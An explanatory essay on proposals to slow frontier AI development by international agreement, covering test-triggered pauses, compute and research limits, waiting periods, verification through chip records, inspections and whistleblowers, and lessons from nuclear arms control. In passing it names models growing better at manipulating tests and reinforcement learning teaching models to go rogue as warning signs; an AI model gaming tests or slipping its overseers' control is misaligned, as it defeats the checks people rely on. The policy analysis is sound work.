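In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not stop quickly. No leading developer stopped. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous agents.

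In June 2026 OpenAI published *Built to benefit everyone: our plan*, and Anthropic called for a lawful way for developers to slow down together and check on one another. The next month, OpenAI employee Jason Wolfe summarized his company's position as being that democratic processes, not individual companies, should decide the pace of progress. Mowshowitz collects Wolfe's comment and many similar ones in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

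The employees' petition about competitive pressure, *Pacing the Frontier*, prompted those comments. It had 1,224 signatures by July 28. The signers asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development if that became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By a count that evening, they included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

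The request was modest enough that it could attract people who disagreed about almost everything else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of them. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the statement badly understates the danger. Soares wrote that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about it as much as they disagree about AI.

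Amodei's September essay proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments where antitrust law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it.

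In November, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would include risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement by requiring a wait before a new model may help build the next. Models could cross certain ability thresholds only if their safety and security had improved to match. Amodei still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project disagree. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Their long-term plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

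According to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries on November 23 to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. That would be fast for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union took six years, with interruptions, to negotiate their 1987 ban on medium-range missiles.

### Why it matters who slows down

A slowdown can preserve a developer's lead or eliminate it. If the leader scores 100 on an index of ability, its follower scores 93, and both gain 14 points a year, the follower is six months behind.

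| | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | How far behind the follower is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows down | 114 | 107 | 7 points, or six months |
| Only the leader halves its pace | 107 | 107 | Level |
| Both halve their pace | 107 | 100 | 7 points, or a year |
| Neither may go above 100 | 100 | 100 | Level |

A leader that slows down alone loses its whole advantage in a year. If both developers halve their pace, the gap stays at 7 points but becomes a lead of a year instead of six months, so the leader can spend more time on safety without being overtaken. This is what Amodei means when he says coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead.

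The follower may see the same arrangement as a way to keep it in second place, since catching up would take twice as long. The follower would do better under a fixed ceiling, because the leader would have to stop at 100 and the follower would catch up six months later. If American and Chinese negotiators argued about the form of a limit, they would therefore also be arguing about who kept the lead.

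The example assumes that the follower's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. If the follower relies partly on copying, its progress might drop to 10 points a year when the leader halves its own pace, and the gap would then take two years and four months to close. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses this argument to defend slowing American companies before any international agreement.

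### What an agreement could limit

The oldest detailed design makes a pause depend on test results. In *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper for the research institute GovAI, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should stop training that model and any similar ones. The developer would also keep them off the market, restrict access to similar models it had already released, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would be told and would do the same. Everyone would resume once the first developer had analysed the problem and brought its precautions up to an agreed level.

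Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement to pause. They could all hire the same auditor, who would tell the others when one company's model failed a test. Finally, the law could require both the tests and the pauses. The shared auditor might also reduce the antitrust problem, because competitors wouldn't have to exchange test results directly.

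Under this scheme, a company that finds a danger doesn't fall behind by stopping, because its rivals stop too. But a company could avoid having to stop by not looking for dangers, so somebody else should run the tests. Alaga and Schuett leave open how bad a result must be to require a stop, and which models count as similar. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, Google could have argued that its own models were nothing like OpenAI's research model.

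In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, applies the idea to governments. Wagman thinks Washington and Beijing could more easily agree on when to pause development than on a permanent limit to its speed. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or models becoming better at manipulating tests. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, both countries would stop specified kinds of development before anyone built a dangerous system. The hard part would be setting the thresholds. Reasonable people could disagree, for example, about whether Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research should already have triggered a pause.

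*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a numerical **limit on training compute**. Two would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence above 10²⁵. A third would ban runs above 10²⁵. MIRI's draft treaty is the strictest, with a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring above 10²².

MIRI's draft treaty would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. It sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model, and requires monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a group of chips below the monitoring threshold could not easily be used to break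 the ban.

People could keep using existing models that are safe, but nobody could legally repeat even the training of Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that took almost 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency kept growing sixfold a year, though, after about two and a half years developers could train a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP without exceeding the limit. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer, though research is much harder to police than the size of a training run.

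**Limits on research compute** restrict how a company divides its chips among different uses, not how it trains any one model. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so auditors would mainly check that the company had published the code and results of its safety research. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would then have to publish discoveries it had paid for, and its rivals could use them for free.

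Companies could cheat in other ways. A friendly customer could use the model to generate training data and sell it back, so developers would have to stop buying such data and stop training on customers' records. The AI Futures Project also concedes that keeping the percentage constant would provide most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. Extra time would be more useful later, when the risks are greater and AI can do more of the safety research.

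**Limits on a model's abilities** come closest to addressing what people worry about. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) expects further "transformative capabilities" when pretraining loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70 (GPT-4.5's was 0.876), but says he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes "common limits" that could be lifted when certain milestones are met, one of which is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

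Companies would first have to measure loss in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same passage, but one company divides it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their average losses are 0.80 and 0.625. A rule against going below 0.70 would stop only the second. Inspectors could avoid this by using the same test passages for everyone and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

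Deliberate cheating would be harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −log 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI researcher better than any person. They would still welcome the limit as one part of a larger agreement.

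**Waiting periods** are meant to slow the feedback loop in which better models speed up AI research. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", in a passage that Gould and Bostock quote. He proposes 60 to 90 days, which an agency could substantially lengthen. Lifland and colleagues estimate that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The AI Futures Project has suggested a nine-month wait.

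If the fear that a new model will greatly speed up AI research is wrong, a company loses little by waiting to use it for that research. The wait might also let the public use the model before the developer uses it to build the next one, reversing the usual order. But auditors would have to decide which uses counted as AI research, and allow exceptions for testing and safety work.

A government could instead set a **limit on risk** and let each company decide how to meet it. The AI Futures Project gives the example of limiting each company to a 1% chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors, and admits that this risk is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk limit would reward a developer for choosing a safer method, even if the company didn't slow down, but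 the estimates would be little more than informed opinion.

### How could anyone check?

Inspectors have to be quick as well as accurate. In the example, suppose both developers agree to halve their pace but the follower secretly continues at 14 points a year. It will catch up with the leader after a year. If inspectors find out within three months, the follower will still be at least 5.25 points behind, and the leader can speed up again before losing its lead.

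Most research on verification deals with limits on compute. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) write that an ideal agreement might require an international body to approve a developer's case that its model was safe. They explain that the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for this, and study limits on pretraining compute as a substitute.

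**Chip records** can show how many AI chips exist and who bought them. Only a few companies can make the necessary parts and equipment. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms produce the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is concentrated enough to track every new chip from the factory to a known data centre.

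Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, but might be unable to account for about a million. Smuggling makes the records less reliable, and China's growing chip industry could eventually produce chips that foreigners never see. Even so, tracking chips is one of the methods closest to being ready, because manufacturers already keep production and sales records, though no international body has the right to see them.

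**Data-centre inspections** can show how many chips a site contains and whether they are running. Inspectors can install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic and, if serious doubts remain, have the site shut down. They can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Inspections need permission more than new technology. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include them, and six would also allow challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice.

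Somebody still has to find the suspicious sites. **Energy use** can help, because a data centre draws a large and nearly constant amount of electricity, and has to get rid of the heat. Satellites can see the cooling equipment of a large site. The method works less well as sites get smaller:

| H100s at the site | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
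| 100,000 | A very large site that is difficult to hide | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or chillers too big for the building | 3 days | 9 months |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hotel or supermarket | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9 months | 79 years |

Training a model past a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would take either a conspicuous site or a long time. A limit of 10²⁴ is much harder to enforce, because someone could exceed it within a month in a building that looks like a supermarket from above. This is a difficulty for MIRI's proposal, and for any limit that has to be lowered as training becomes more efficient.

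Electricity records have similar limits. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, but so do many cryptocurrency mines and factories. Investigators also need the power company's help to see the records. Governments could already use satellites and energy data to look for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that an owner who tried to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might succeed, though intelligence agencies may be better at finding one than the public research suggests.

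**Secure logs of workloads** could show what known chips have been doing. Hardware on or near the chips would record their activity, and the developer would declare its training runs. Inspectors would then rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results matched. In principle, they could do this without learning the developer's secrets. The logs would miss any chip outside the system, and a government with physical control of the hardware might be able to falsify the logs. This method is the least ready. Researchers have published many designs, but nobody has shown that any of them would withstand a determined attack by a major power.

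**Inspectors on site** can check compliance with rules that hardware can't. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies. They could read, but not alter, internal messages, code and records of computer use, and they could question staff. They could then check how much work AI agents did without supervision, or what abilities a company was training into a model after pretraining. They would miss a secret project elsewhere, and staff could mislead them.

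The method already exists, and companies have begun to admit embedded evaluators, but those evaluators come from organizations the companies chose. Inspectors from a rival country would be far harder to accept, because a leader that showed its methods to a follower could lose its advantage even if both kept the agreement. AI Frontiers argues that AI companies' security is so poor that rival governments can steal their secrets anyway, but inspectors who read everything every day would learn more than a government that stole some secrets. Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment to keep other developers from using it, and would be very unlikely to show the same evidence to Chinese officials. A neutral team that reported only whether a company had broken the rules would be more realistic.

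**Whistleblowers** may be the only way to learn that a hidden project exists or that managers intend to deceive inspectors. Any of the many people involved in a large training run could report it, but a small project has fewer potential witnesses, and an employee in an authoritarian country would take a serious risk by talking to foreigners. Some countries and American states already protect employees who report dangers, but an international agreement would also need to give informants a safe way to contact inspectors abroad and somewhere to live afterwards.

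Inspectors would combine these methods. If three methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden site within a year, and worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87.5%. In practice the chance would be lower, since a government that could evade one method would probably have prepared for the others.

### What nuclear arms control can teach

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's weapons even though they didn't trust each other. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Russian town of Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Under later treaties, each side's inspectors visited the other's bases and counted warheads.

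The two countries also worked together on ways to check compliance. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they argued for years about how to measure an explosion from far away. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a blast at its own test site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) treats this experiment as a precedent for AI. American and Chinese engineers could test a logging device on each other's chips long before their governments agreed on any limit.

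After the 1991 Gulf War, nuclear inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to build a bomb, partly at a site they had regularly visited. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's declarations are both correct and complete. An AI agreement would need both checks, because inspecting every declared data centre would not reveal an undeclared one.

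AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons in other respects. Nuclear inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure stays the same, whereas the equivalent threshold for AI falls sixfold a year. The same chips can train a dangerous model or help a hospital, while a missile has no peaceful use. A thief can also copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, which is impossible with a warhead. In this respect AI software is more like biological weapons, which small laboratories can develop. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

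Arms control can also break down when relations worsen. Inspections under New START, the most recent arms treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed.

### Objections to slowing down

Slower progress would delay AI's benefits. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay would, as a rough estimate, lead to 600,000 deaths. The delay would still be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by more than 0.0075 percentage points. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is impossible, or that a delay wouldn't make it less likely, will count only the 600,000 deaths. The loss would be smaller under a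 limit on research compute, since companies would move their chips to serving customers and people could make more use of existing models.

A slowdown might also end in a sudden jump. In the example, two developers that spent a year at half speed would be 7 points below their old course. If they had kept buying chips and improving their methods, they might make up those points within a month of the limit's end, making six months of ordinary progress in one. Larsen and colleagues accept that nearly every kind of slowdown has this problem. Companies can move chips from serving customers back to research, and a model held back by a waiting period is ready to use the day the period ends. They think a slowdown does net harm only if the danger from the later burst outweighs the value of the time gained. Governments could reduce the danger by lifting a limit gradually, or by slowing chip production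 as well.

Cheating is a stronger objection to an agreement between countries than to one within a country, where courts can punish offenders. Koopmanschap and Barten don't address what should happen after inspectors catch a violation. The simplest response is for the other side to speed up again, but that threat is credible only if it has kept its staff and computers ready. Wagman wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences bad enough that complying is the rational choice. Efforts against money laundering offer a model. The Financial Action Task Force, whose risk group Wagman once chaired, publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and foreign banks become more wary of doing business with them. In AI, a country that refused inspection could lose access to foreign chips, though this would hurt China less as its own chip industry improved.

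Officials could abuse the power to slow AI development. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches for chips. An official who controlled these could ruin a company for political reasons, or spare a favourite. Karpf objects to letting AI companies set the pace themselves, but a government that controlled both the limit and the exceptions would be no easier to trust. Uniform numerical limits are harder to abuse than limits on estimated risk, because an official who wanted to punish one company would have to slow all of them. Court review and an expiry date would give further protection.

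Finally, a delay achieves little unless people use it well. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that time is now scarcer than chips, energy or money in the effort to keep AI under control. AI Frontiers proposes using the delay to make models harder to misuse, find out why reinforcement learning sometimes teaches them to go rogue, and isolate training from outside networks. Legislators and voters would also have longer to decide how to share the gains from AI. An introduction to the Institute for Progress's essay on the subject also suggests improving security at biology laboratories. Researchers can begin most of this work without a slowdown, but they may not finish before much stronger models arrive.

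People who favour slowing down disagree about how long a slowdown would need to last. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland and colleagues think it would take many years to make superintelligence safe with high confidence, far longer than the American lead over China, so they consider an international agreement probably necessary. Since nobody can settle this in advance, an agreement could name the results that would end each stage, as Pachocki suggests, so that its length depended on what researchers had learned. Developers eager to move on would then have a reason to pay for the safety work, but also to declare it finished too early, so someone else would have to judge the results.
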